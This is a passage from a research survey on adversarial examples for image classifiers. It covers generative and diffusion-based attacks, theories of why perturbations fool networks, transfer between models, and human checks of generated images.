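The images were also not perfectly realistic. When people saw one beside a real digit, they picked out the generated image 76.8% of the time for the first classifier and 78.2% for the second, where guessing would give 50%. They picked out perturbed real digits more often, 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, when the perturbations were large enough to fool the classifiers about as often as the generated images did.

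The search also worked against classifiers trained on adversarial examples. The two columns below are only roughly comparable, because the perturbation attacks could produce any wrong label within a limit on pixel changes, while the searches had to produce one particular wrong label but had no such limit.

| Task | Perturbation attack | Search over latent codes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10.4% | 85.2% |
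| Photographed house numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Faces, labelled female or male | 20.5% | 91.1% |

Most of these images fooled only the classifier they were made for. Song and colleagues tested five other classifiers on the MNIST images whose intended digit people had confirmed, and these mislabelled between 4.9% and 22.9% of the images. The network with the lowest rate had the same architecture as the target but was trained in the ordinary way.

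### Why a small-perturbation guarantee does not apply

A certificate for an image x is a proof that every image x′ within the budget gets the same label:

if ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 0.1, then f(x′) = f(x)

The proof covers a small box around one known image. A digit drawn from a latent code is usually outside all the boxes around the certified images. Even moving a pen stroke sideways by its own width turns some pixels from black to white, a change of 1.0, which is ten times the budget. The proof remains correct, and Song and colleagues say that their attack does not break it.

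Certifying the generated image itself would not help either, because a certificate guarantees only that the target's answer is stable. If the target labels a clear 3 as an 8, the certificate would only prove that the target also labels slightly altered copies as an 8.

### Retraining the generator

A separate search for every image is slow. In *AT-GAN* (2019), Wang, He and colleagues avoid it by changing the generator's weights, which turns the generator into an attacker model. They first train an ordinary GAN that takes a label. They then make a copy of its generator and train the copy to minimise:

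loss = α · (target's loss for the wrong label) + β · ‖G_original(z, y) + ρ − G_attack(z, y)‖₂

Both generators receive the same code z and label y. The loss rewards the copy for images that the target mislabels, but penalises it for images far from the original generator's output. The term ρ is a small amount of random noise. After training, any latent code should give an adversarial image in one pass. Wang and colleagues report 0.2 seconds for 1,000 MNIST images, compared with at least two and a half minutes for the search by Song and colleagues.

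AT-GAN resembles a perturbation network more than the phrase "from scratch" suggests. Like Baluja and Fischer's attacker, it is penalized for moving away from a starting image, but its starting image is generated rather than real. This helps against defended models because the generated images are not in any dataset. On an MNIST classifier trained against projected gradient descent, the attack success rate was 91.4% for AT-GAN, 84.6% for the latent search and 5.9% for projected gradient descent.

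Wang and colleagues argue that the images are realistic by showing samples and a two-dimensional map in which the classes stay separate. They also prove that the attacking generator's distribution approaches the original's as the distance between their outputs goes to zero. But the attack has to change the images enough to change the target's answer, which limits how small that distance can get. Neither argument establishes which digit people see in the images, so it is still necessary to ask them.

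### Sampling at a chosen confidence

These searches aim for mistakes, and may end well past the decision border. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Bayes-TrEx*, instead let the user choose the output probabilities, such as 50% for a 1 and 50% for a 7, and then sample images that receive them. With two classes, the method gives each latent code a weight:

weight(z) = p(z) · exp(−(f(g(z)) − 0.5)² / (2σ²))

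Here p(z) is how common the code is under the generator's normal distribution of codes, and f(g(z)) is the target's output for the resulting image. Almost no image gets exactly 0.5, so σ lets outputs near 0.5 count too. With the chosen σ of 0.05, an output of 0.6 gets 14% of the weight that 0.5 would get, and an output of 0.9 gets almost none.

Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method, then moves from code to code so that, over a long run, it visits each region in proportion to its weight. The negative logarithm of the weight gives the same squared distance from 0.5 as the Gaussian loss in *GASTeNv2*, plus a penalty for unusual codes. But the aim of sampling is to cover all the suitable codes instead of settling on the best one, so repeating a single image would not achieve it. In practice, the sampler can still miss regions that are hard to reach.

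Booth and colleagues found images on the border between two digits for 38 of the 45 possible pairs of MNIST digits. For the 1 and the 7, the classifier gave each class an average probability of 49% on the sampled images. Only 12 of the 10,000 MNIST test images had two classes with probabilities between 40% and 60%, and these covered ten pairs.

These samples came from a variational autoencoder, a generator that tends to make blurry pictures. With a GAN, whose pictures were sharper and much closer to real digits, the sampler rarely found ambiguous ones. Either the sampler worked badly with the GAN, or the classifier was rarely undecided about sharp digits. To find out which, Booth and colleagues trained a classifier to split its probability evenly between each digit and the next one. The sampler then succeeded with the same GAN on all ten pairs, so they concluded that an ordinary classifier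 is rarely undecided about sharp digits.

The test was easy because every clear digit was a solution. It shows that the sampler can work with the GAN, but not that it would find a narrow band of borderline images. Still, the conclusion is consistent with the results for GASTeN, whose generated images also became less realistic as they approached the border.

Bayes-TrEx can also search for a classifier's confident mistakes. Booth and colleagues trained a GAN on every digit except one, then sampled images that the classifier confidently assigned to the missing digit. If the GAN cannot draw that digit, every such image is an error. When they left out 1s, the sampler found thin 8s that the classifier labeled as 1s. This method doesn't rely on the generator to draw one intended class, though a thin enough 8 may look like a 1 to people too.

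### How diffusion models make a picture

Newer attacks use diffusion models, which generate detailed photographs far better than the GANs in these experiments. Training adds random noise to real images, and a network learns to estimate it. To make an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps.

A text prompt steers the process. At each step, the network estimates the noise once without the prompt, giving n, and once with it, giving n_tiger for the prompt "tiger". The difference between the two points towards pictures of tigers, and the model exaggerates it:

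guided estimate = n + 7.5 · (n_tiger − n)

An attacker can add a push from the target model. If the picture should show a tiger but the target should answer "toilet paper", each step also follows the gradient g, the direction in which the target's probability for toilet paper rises fastest:

guided estimate = n + 7.5 · (n_tiger − n) − s · g

The number s sets the strength of the push, which also depends on the amount of noise left. The minus sign is there because the model subtracts the estimate from the picture. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, call this method adversarial classifier guidance and use it as their main comparison. (Researchers have also steered generators towards images that divide human observers.)

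### Why plain guidance falls short

Plain guidance fools the target almost every time, but it seems to do so with an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Collins and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model pulls the picture towards realistic images while the target's gradient pulls it towards the nearest image that the target misclassifies. Adversarial examples lie extremely close to ordinary images, so a normal picture of a tiger with a barely visible change can be both realistic and misclassified.

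The defence tests support this explanation. When ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, averaged its predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of each image, plain guidance's success rate fell from 99.6% to 35.2%. These transformations usually disrupt small perturbations.

NatADiff tries to put visible features of the wrong class into the picture instead. It makes four changes:

- It gives the target an estimate of the finished picture at each step, since an ordinary classifier has never learned to read noisy images.
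- It averages the target's scores over several transformed copies of that estimate, which weakens the gradient towards small perturbations.
- It adds boundary guidance, a pull from a second prompt that names both classes, such as "toilet paper and tiger".
- During part of the process it repeatedly adds some noise back and removes it again, which gives the model a chance to repair damage from the other pushes.

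Boundary guidance has a strength μ between 0 and 1. At the value used in the main experiments, 0.2, the estimate becomes:

guided estimate = n + 6 · (n_tiger − n) + 1.5 · (n_both − n) − s · g

NatADiff's "boundary" is a mixture of two concepts in the image generator. The formula does not require the target classifier to give equal probabilities, and the gradient keeps pushing towards the wrong class, so the outputs need not be borderline inputs for the target.

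### How well NatADiff works

Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images per experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested them on nine ImageNet classifiers. The wrong class was either random or the one whose name was closest in meaning to the true class. They counted any wrong answer as a success, even when the attack had aimed for a particular class. Their published averages include the classifier whose gradients guided the attack, so the table separates it from the other eight:

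| Images made using ResNet-50 | Errors by ResNet-50 | Average errors by eight other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, no attack | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| Projected gradient descent | 99.4% | 7.3% |
| Plain guidance, random wrong class | 99.6% | 31.4% |
| Plain guidance, similar wrong class | 99.9% | 38.9% |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 96.9% | 51.8% |
| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 99.3% | 64.3% |

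NatADiff transferred much better than plain guidance across eight other classifiers, two of which had been trained on adversarial examples. It also kept most of its success when ResNet-50 averaged its predictions over transformed copies of each image, with a success rate of 85.7% for random wrong classes. However, it takes about 103 seconds per image, compared with 0.3 for projected gradient descent.

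The photographs are a poor baseline for judging the transfer rates, however, because classifiers may make more mistakes on generated pictures even without an attack. With random wrong classes, classifiers that plain guidance had not used misclassified roughly 26% to 40% of its pictures, whichever classifier had guided it. Its success rate on ResNet-50 fell into the same range once transformations had disrupted the perturbation. Perhaps about three in ten of Stable Diffusion's pictures would be "misclassified" without an attack, some of them because they do not show quite the right class. If so, NatADiff adds closer to 20 percentage points than 46 to the transfer rate for random wrong classes.

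Boundary guidance accounts for only part of that. Setting its strength to zero lowered the average on the other eight classifiers from 51.8% to 46.7%, while removing the transformed copies lowered it to 42.4%. A strength of 0.5 raised it to 65.9%, but some pictures then showed both objects, and others showed only the wrong one. If a picture contains both a tiger and a toilet roll, a classifier that labels it "toilet paper" is not clearly wrong.

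The highest average success rate, for targeted attacks guided by the large vision transformer ViT-H, has a similar problem. Collins and colleagues say visual defects in those images inflated it. They also claim that NatADiff's images resemble naturally occurring mistakes more than images made with plain guidance do. They compared both sets with a collection of photographs that classifiers get wrong, using FID, where lower means closer. NatADiff's images were closer for random wrong classes (77.3 against 92.4) but not for wrong classes similar to the true one (95.9 against 92.7).

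### Adjusting the code of a real photograph

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder to alter an existing photograph, without generating a new picture. The attack compresses the photograph into a latent code, adjusts the code for 150 steps to raise a surrogate classifier's loss, and decodes the result. Each step averages the loss over four randomly resized and cropped versions of the image, and every tenth step also smooths the change to the code.

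The decoder tends to turn changes in the code into broad, smooth changes in the picture, which transferred to other classifiers better than fine pixel noise. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded on an average of 88.7% of images across eight other classifiers, compared with 82.2% for the strongest competing attack. Its lead was largest on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, at 71.3% against 49.5% for the next best. Compressing and decoding the photographs without any attack gave an average error rate of 10.2%, so the autoencoder alone accounts for little of the attack's success.

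These rates are not directly comparable with NatADiff's because the classifiers and starting images differ. The attack also changes images more than its nominal budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale implies, because the loss penalises changes beyond the budget but does not forbid them. The reported image quality, a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.3 decibels, corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 20. An image within the budget would have a ratio of at least 24.0. Some of the advantage over attacks with a strict limit may therefore come from larger changes.

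The eight participants could usually tell that the attacked photographs had been modified. They judged them to be unmodified in 19.0% of trials, compared with 91.5% for clean ones. Shaar and colleagues did not ask what the photographs showed. As long as the object remains recognisable, the photograph's original label is a reasonable guide to its content, and a more reliable starting point than a prompt or label given to a generator.

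### Is the intended class the true class?

When an image comes from a latent code or a prompt, its "correct" label is usually just the class the generator was meant to draw. The attack selects images that the target classifies differently from this intended label, and those include the generator's own mistakes. These mistakes can therefore be more common among the selected images than in a random sample of the generator's output, so even a generator that is right 99% of the time may not be reliable enough.

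Suppose a generator makes 10,000 digits and draws the wrong one 1% of the time. The target mislabels 1% of the correctly drawn digits, and recognises the wrongly drawn ones for what they are:

- 9,900 digits are correct, and the target mislabels 99 of them.
- 100 digits are wrong, and the target disagrees with the intended label on all 100.

Half of the apparent errors occur because the generator drew the wrong digit. If the target mislabeled only 0.1% of the correctly drawn digits, the generator would cause about 91% of the apparent errors. The intended label of an apparent error is therefore less reliable when the classifier is better. A gradient search can be worse than this random selection because it can lower its loss by making the generator draw the wrong class.

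In the human checks by Song and colleagues, how often people confirmed the intended label varied between classes. Against the two certified classifiers, people confirmed the intended digit in more than 80% of the images for every digit except 1. For 1, they confirmed only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images. The overall rates of 86.6% and 88.8% don't show that about half of the supposed errors in this class are invalid or have the wrong label. Counting only the images that people confirm, as Song and colleagues did before testing transfer, solves the problem but requires more labelling.

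The check on NatADiff was less demanding. Collins and colleagues showed 60 images to 22 people, who reported the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. These were the only three options, so people could not report that a picture contained both objects. The study also used only 148 easily recognised classes, while the success rates cover all 1,000.

Even if the 9% is accurate, it affects the transfer rate more than the success rate on the original target. Any accurate classifier will disagree with the intended label of a picture that shows something else, so such pictures transfer almost automatically. They could account for up to 9 percentage points of the 51.8% transfer rate for random wrong classes. The transfer rate for similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, is the highest but also the more doubtful. It depends on Stable Diffusion having drawn exactly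 the right breed, and the participants never had to judge breeds that only a specialist could tell apart.

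## Why the inputs fool a model, and why they often fool others

Classifiers have trouble with pictures that mix features of two classes. Digit classifiers all have a border somewhere between 5s and 3s, so a good blend of the two should leave several of them undecided. Visible features of the wrong class may also explain why NatADiff's pictures fooled other classifiers more often than pictures made with plain guidance did.

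It is harder to explain why a small perturbation fools a model, because the altered picture still clearly shows its original class. The same is true of some images generated from scratch. Song and colleagues, for example, found legible digits by searching latent codes, and most of these fooled only the classifier under attack. Researchers have offered three main explanations: many tiny changes add up, decision boundaries lie close to real images, and classifiers use predictive features that people ignore.

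### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues trace the problem to simple addition. If an attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers a linear classifier's score, the effects add up:

change in score = ε · n · m

Here n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of the weights. An L∞ budget limits ε but not the total, which grows with n. Suppose the score is 8 and every weight has a size of 0.1:

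- An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the score changes by 78.4ε. A change of about 0.10 per pixel cancels it.
- A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the score changes by about 15,053ε. A change of about 0.0005 per value cancels it.

On a scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary image file stores values in steps of about 0.004, so rounding would erase a change of 0.0005. But the attacker could get the same effect by changing about one value in seven by a full step.

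Random noise of the same size changes the score much less because most of its effects cancel out. If each of the 784 pixels moves up or down by 0.10 at random, the score typically changes by about 0.3, not 8.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be fooled, partly because designers choose nearly linear units that are easy to train. When they moved a digit steadily in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method, the network's class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This counts against Szegedy and colleagues' earlier suggestion that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets scattered through the space of images. Truly linear classifiers also fail, and one that separated 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% wrong at a budget of 0.25.

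Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score also grows with the size of the image. The photograph in the example has 192 times as many values as the digit, but the example keeps the score at 8 for both. If the score also grew 192-fold, to 1,536, cancelling it would again take a change of about 0.10 per value.

To test this, they enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. Making the classifier mislabel 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The enlarged digits contain no new detail, so the result may not carry over to photographs, but it shows that adding pixels is not enough to make a classifier more vulnerable.

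Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. Half of each image was noise, and the other half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise and to weight the rest evenly. An attacker can reach its border only by turning the black or white half grey, which anyone would notice. Whether a linear classifier is vulnerable therefore depends on where training puts its border.

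### Borders lie close to the data

In Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, real images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values. The border between classes has to separate the images within that part, but it also extends beyond it, where no training examples constrain it. The border can therefore tilt until it runs close to the real images while still separating them correctly.

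Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, and the second is always within 0.001 of zero.

- A classifier with the score x₁ has its border at a distance of 1 from the input (1, 0).
- A classifier with the score x₁ + 100x₂ gives every real input the same label as the first, but its border is only about 0.01 away.

An attacker can fool the second classifier by lowering x₂ by slightly more than 0.01. Random noise would rarely do this in an image with thousands of dimensions, because very little of it would point towards the border.

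In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers on MNIST, the vulnerability depended on regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. With a strong penalty, the border lay roughly midway between the average images of the two classes, and attacks were weakest. With a weak penalty, the border tilted to fit the training data more closely, and smaller changes to an image were enough to fool the classifier. They conclude that the strongest adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting.

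Universal perturbations are further evidence about the geometry of a classifier's borders. A single pattern can change the label of most images, which would be impossible if the border faced a different way near every image. The borders near different images must therefore have directions in common. Poursaeed and colleagues cite a later analysis by the discoverers of universal perturbations, which links how well a classifier resists such patterns to the geometry of its borders. But the linear explanation also predicts shared directions, because a linear classifier has the same weights everywhere.

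Earlier experiments cited in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) found some adversarial examples inside the region of real data, so lying outside that region cannot fully explain why they fool a model. The paper proposes a different geometric cause, which is that the set of inputs a network classifies as one class has too many dimensions. Such a set can extend in so many directions that it passes close to images of other classes.

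### Classifiers use features that people ignore

Tilting the border might also make a classifier more accurate. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that images contain patterns that predict the label well, even though people don't notice them and small perturbations can reverse them. Training only for accuracy does not penalize a classifier for using these patterns.

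They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, two averages matter:

- f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label.
- f is robustly useful if the average is still above zero after an attacker has made the worst change to each image that the budget allows.

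A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is called non-robust. In a small version of the case that Ilyas and colleagues analyse mathematically, two independent features follow bell curves with these values:

| Feature | Average in each class | Standard deviation | Accuracy if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible shape | +1 or −1 | 1 | 84.1% |
| Faint texture | +0.1 or −0.1 | 0.05 | 97.7% |

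The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its average divided by the square of its standard deviation, which gives weights of 1 for shape and 40 for texture. It is 98.7% accurate, but a typical input is only 0.125 from its border, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses shape alone. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 can reverse the texture but only reduce the shape from 1 to 0.8.

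This border is tilted much like the one in the previous example, but here the tilt improves accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues devised an experiment that can distinguish a useful tilt from a useless one:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Take an image of a dog, for example, and add a small perturbation that makes the classifier answer "cat".
3. Label the altered image "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
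4. Train a new classifier only on images made this way, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new one would learn nothing from them about real cats. In fact it learned a good deal:

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
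| New labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a perturbation may add a little of the new class's visible features, and they cite Gabriel Goh's analysis showing that this could give a classifier a small amount of accuracy when the new labels are random. Choosing the new labels by a fixed rule is a harder test. If every dog is labelled "cat", visible dog features predict "cat" in training, and a classifier that relied on them would mislabel real dogs. The classifier trained under the fixed rule still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%.

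These results are hard to reconcile with overfitting as the main cause, because patterns specific to one training set would not help with new images. Ilyas and colleagues also ran roughly the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images to keep mainly the features used by a classifier trained to resist attack. A classifier given ordinary training on the rebuilt images had some resistance too, so vulnerability depends partly on the data.

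Not all adversarial examples fit this explanation. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled their target but did not transfer, and a new classifier trained on them could not learn the task. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and claim only that non-robust features are one sufficient cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not.

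### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five collections of medical images. The new training images would look unchanged but wrongly labelled to a radiologist. Classifiers trained on them could still learn the real task, which extends the finding beyond everyday photographs.

Other work questions how useful these features are. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes a 2023 argument that they help only when a network learns from labels. The paper itself argues that they can mislead a classifier even without an attack. It identifies ordinary test images on which classifiers trained to resist attack do better than standard ones. This is weak evidence on its own, because any two classifiers will differ on some images, but the paper also reports causal evidence for how the features interfere.

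Some defences are already based on the feature explanation. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a module that scales down a network's internal activity to weaken harmful signals. The module raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 49.1% to 58.7% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent, but only from 44.3% to 47.3% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. These gains don't test the explanation, because rescaling could help regardless of what the activity represents.

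A rival explanation starts from how networks store features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. For example, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that ResNet-18 calculates 1,000 ImageNet scores from only 512 numbers. Each feature's reading therefore includes some interference from the others:

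reading of feature j = its own activity + sum of (activity of feature i × overlap of i with j)

Suppose 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.05. A natural image might fully activate three of them, which adds 0.15 to the reading for feature j. An attacker who activates all 100 at a strength of 0.2 adds 1.0, as much as if feature j itself were fully present. This perturbation exploits the way the network compresses its features, and it doesn't need to contain anything that predicts the new label.

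In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that changing the amount of superposition in toy models changed their robustness, and that training the models for robustness changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet-18, a full-sized network, they tested only the effect of training for robustness. That result is consistent with superposition causing vulnerability, but it does not show that reducing superposition would make the network more robust. The superposition explanation would also need to account for the relabelling results, perhaps by treating superposition as a second cause alongside non-robust features.

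### What this means for an attacker model

An attacker model uses the same weights for every image, so it benefits mainly from weaknesses that recur. The explanations differ on what those recurring weaknesses should be:

- If vulnerability comes from adding up many small changes, an attacker model should learn a few simple patterns aligned with the target's weights.
- If it comes from nearby borders, the attacker should succeed to the extent that borders near different images face the same way, and it should need many training images to find those directions.
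- If it comes from non-robust features, the attacker should learn to add features of the new class, and another classifier should be able to learn from the results.
- If it comes from superposition, the attacker should learn combinations of features that interfere with the correct class. Once training has fixed the overlaps, the same combinations could work on many images.

Results from earlier attackers match several of these predictions. The untargeted generators of Poursaeed and colleagues converged on simple patterns, as the first explanation predicts. The universal perturbations of Mopuri and colleagues worked much better after training on more images, as the second predicts. Targeted patterns contained recognisable parts of the chosen class, such as a soccer ball. This fits the third prediction only loosely, because people can see a soccer ball, whereas Ilyas and colleagues focus mainly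 on features that people overlook.

These results don't rule out any of the explanations. Repeating the relabelling experiment with perturbations from a trained generator would be more informative. The generator must have found useful features if a new classifier learned the real task from them, or flaws that recur across images but don't help classify them if the classifier learned nothing.

### Why attacks transfer

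In each explanation, adversarial inputs transfer between models because the models are similar. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, they made adversarial digits for a deep network and gave them to two simpler models, a linear one and an RBF network, which responds strongly only near certain fixed points.

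When the deep network and the linear model both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network. Chance agreement would be about 11% if wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine other digits. The stronger agreement with the linear model supports their explanation, but some of the agreement may arise because certain digits look alike, so that many kinds of model would mistake a damaged 4 for a 9.

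Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer between models to shared non-robust features. They trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned the real task best from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs make a small sample, but Nakkiran's results also support this explanation, since his perturbations neither transferred nor helped a new classifier learn.

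Inputs close to one model's border are poor candidates for transfer, because a perturbation that barely fools one model may not fool another, even a similar one. Suppose two linear classifiers each have a border at a distance of 1 from an image, in directions 60 degrees apart. A step of length 1 straight towards the first border covers only half the distance to the second, so the attacker needs a step of length 2 in that direction to reach both.

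A perturbation can also be tailored so closely to one model that it works less well on others. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a 2026 benchmark, compared one large gradient step with ten small ones under the same budget. Against ResNet-50, which supplied the gradients, the single step succeeded on 49.2% of images and the ten steps on 99.6%. Against VGG-16, the single step succeeded on 54.6% and the ten steps on 36.5%. The paper attributes this reversal to overfitting, similar to when a classifier fits its training data too closely to work well on new examples.

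### How well perturbation generators transfer

An attacker that Baluja and Fischer tested for transfer did badly. It made its own target choose the desired digit for 82.5% of images, but the rates for four other classifiers were only 7.7–28.9%. (It is not clear which attacker this was. The caption names one of their three network designs, but an earlier table gives that design a success rate of 77.7% and another one 82.5%.)

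They then trained an attacker against three of the five classifiers at once:

| Classifier tested | Attacker trained on the original target | Attacker trained on three classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Original target | 82.5% | 93.6% (used in training) |
| Same design, different starting weights | 15.7% | 34.7% |
| Second design | 16.1% | 88.1% (used in training) |
| Third design | 7.7% | 82.7% (used in training) |
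| Fourth design | 28.9% | 64.1% |

Success on the two classifiers left out of training more than doubled, though most of the images that fooled either of them fooled only one. Larger changes to the images may account for some of the gain, but they are probably not the main reason. The new attacker has three classifiers to fool but only one similarity penalty, so if the classifiers' losses are added together, the penalty counts for about a third as much as before. This could explain why even the original target classifier did worse. But when the penalty was doubled, transfer was slightly higher on average, at 37.9% and 70.2%.

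In Baluja and Fischer's experiments, transfer was low even to the classifier that differed from the target only in its starting weights. Goodfellow and colleagues found much higher transfer in an ensemble of twelve MNIST networks that differed only in their random seeds. One-step perturbations designed for a single network gave the ensemble an error rate of 87.9%, almost as high as the 91.1% for perturbations designed for all twelve. Their attack accepted any wrong digit and allowed large changes that often pushed images well past the border, whereas Baluja and Fischer required one particular digit and trained their attacker to go only slightly past the border.

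The universal perturbations of Poursaeed and colleagues transferred well between similar networks. Any change of label counts as a success in these results:

| Pattern trained on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.9% | 89.6% | 52.2% |
| VGG-19 | 88.0% | 94.9% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 31.9% | 30.6% | 79.5% |
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 | 90.5% | 90.1% | 54.1% |

The two VGG networks have nearly the same design, and a pattern trained on one worked almost as well on the other. Training a pattern on both raised success against ResNet-152 by only two to five percentage points. A second model that closely resembles the first gives the generator little new information about what classifiers have in common. Baluja and Fischer's additional classifiers had different designs, which may be why adding them helped more.

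Patterns from the VGG networks fooled ResNet-152 about half the time, but the ResNet-152 pattern fooled the VGG networks less than a third of the time. Similarity alone cannot explain this difference. Part of the reason may be that the ResNet-152 pattern was weaker to begin with. Transfer is uneven in other tasks too. In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) found that success against synthetic-image detectors varied with both the detector and the source of the images.

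### Attacking features, and training on other kinds of image

Newer generators try to disturb what classifiers have in common. A network processes an image in layers, each of which outputs a set of numbers called a feature map. According to the 2026 benchmark, features in the middle layers vary less between designs than the final scores do. One generator it tests, LTP, therefore learns to maximise:

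distance(h(x′), h(x))

Here h(x) is a surrogate's feature map for the original image and h(x′) is its feature map for the altered one. This objective needs no labels and does not target a particular wrong class. If other classifiers rely on similar features, disrupting those features should cause these classifiers to make errors too.

A second generator, CDTP, is designed for attackers who may not have images like those the target was built for. It can train on paintings or cartoons and then alter photographs. Its loss compares the surrogate's outputs for the altered and original images, instead of using the altered image alone. This rewards changes that move the output far from where it started, which suits cartoons because they may not belong to any of the surrogate's classes. If the perturbations still work on photographs, they must depend more on how classifiers process images than on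 what the training images showed.

The benchmark also includes three generators that rely on other methods:

- GE-AdvGAN, the successor to AdvGAN, trains on versions of the image with altered frequencies.
- DSVA disrupts features from two vision transformers that learned without labels. (A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches.)
- ADA shifts the regions of the image that most affect the surrogate's answer, and uses different latent codes to vary the result.

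### The generators compared

All five generators had the same 1,000 photographs and an L∞ budget of 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The benchmark measured the share of altered images that each classifier mislabelled. Averaging its results by type of classifier gives:

| Generator | Four convolutional networks | Four vision transformers | Five defended classifiers | All thirteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
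| LTP | 99.2% | 78.9% | 52.7% | 75.1% |
| CDTP | 97.7% | 60.8% | 54.3% | 69.6% |
| DSVA | 84.5% | 53.0% | 42.1% | 58.5% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 82.1% | 23.8% | 51.2% | 52.2% |
| ADA | 79.4% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 44.1% |

LTP had the highest overall average, which supports attacking intermediate features, but DSVA also attacks features and did much worse. The choice of features, the surrogate and the training method may matter as much as the decision to attack features. Every generator was less successful against vision transformers than against convolutional networks, with gaps ranging from about 20 percentage points for LTP to 58 for GE-AdvGAN.

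The benchmark usually uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but its table for these generators does not name one. GE-AdvGAN fooled VGG-16 on 90.1% of images and ResNet-50 on 68.1%, which would be surprising if it had trained against ResNet-50. The generators may have had different surrogates, and some figures for convolutional networks may measure success against the surrogate itself rather than transfer to other models. The benchmark also warns against comparing categories of attack, so the table does not show whether a trained generator transfers better than a gradient search.

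The averages for defended classifiers probably overstate the attacks' effect. One of them, trained on adversarial examples, mislabelled 38–42% of the images from every generator in the table. It also mislabelled 39.7% of the images from the ten-step gradient attack, which transferred poorly to most other classifiers. The benchmark counts every wrong answer, so most of these may be mistakes the classifier would have made without any attack.

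The benchmark's targeted results support this interpretation. Three other generators each targeted a particular wrong label, and none got it from this classifier more than 0.2% of the time. Across all thirteen classifiers, their average success rates were 23.2%, 29.9% and 46.8%. The most successful, M3D, is trained against two surrogates to keep their largest disagreement about the altered images small. A perturbation that exploits a flaw in only one surrogate would make the two disagree, so training steers the generator towards flaws they share.

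## What people see in the generated inputs

An attack success rate fairly measures a classifier's errors only if people would still give the images their original or intended labels. Song and colleagues checked this for their generated digits, but other studies with human participants have tested different things.

Xiao and colleagues used AdvGAN to alter 100 photographs, within an L∞ budget of 0.01, so that Inception-v3 would give each one a randomly chosen wrong label. Fifty online workers saw pairs of original and altered photographs for two seconds per pair, then chose the more realistic one. They picked the altered photograph in 49.4% of 500 choices, very close to the 50% expected from guessing.

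With 500 choices, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 54%, so the alterations are unlikely to have been obvious. But nobody asked the workers what the photographs showed. If AdvGAN had turned every horse into a convincing zebra, the workers would still have picked the altered version about half the time, and Inception-v3 would have been right to answer "zebra". A budget of 0.01 is too small for such a change, so the original labels almost certainly still fit the images. They may not fit when the budget is larger or when the images are made from a latent code.

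People can notice that an image has been altered and still easily name the object in it. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants recognised more than 80% of perturbed images as perturbed when the perturbation budget was 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, but did poorly at small budgets.

### Standard attacks can change the label

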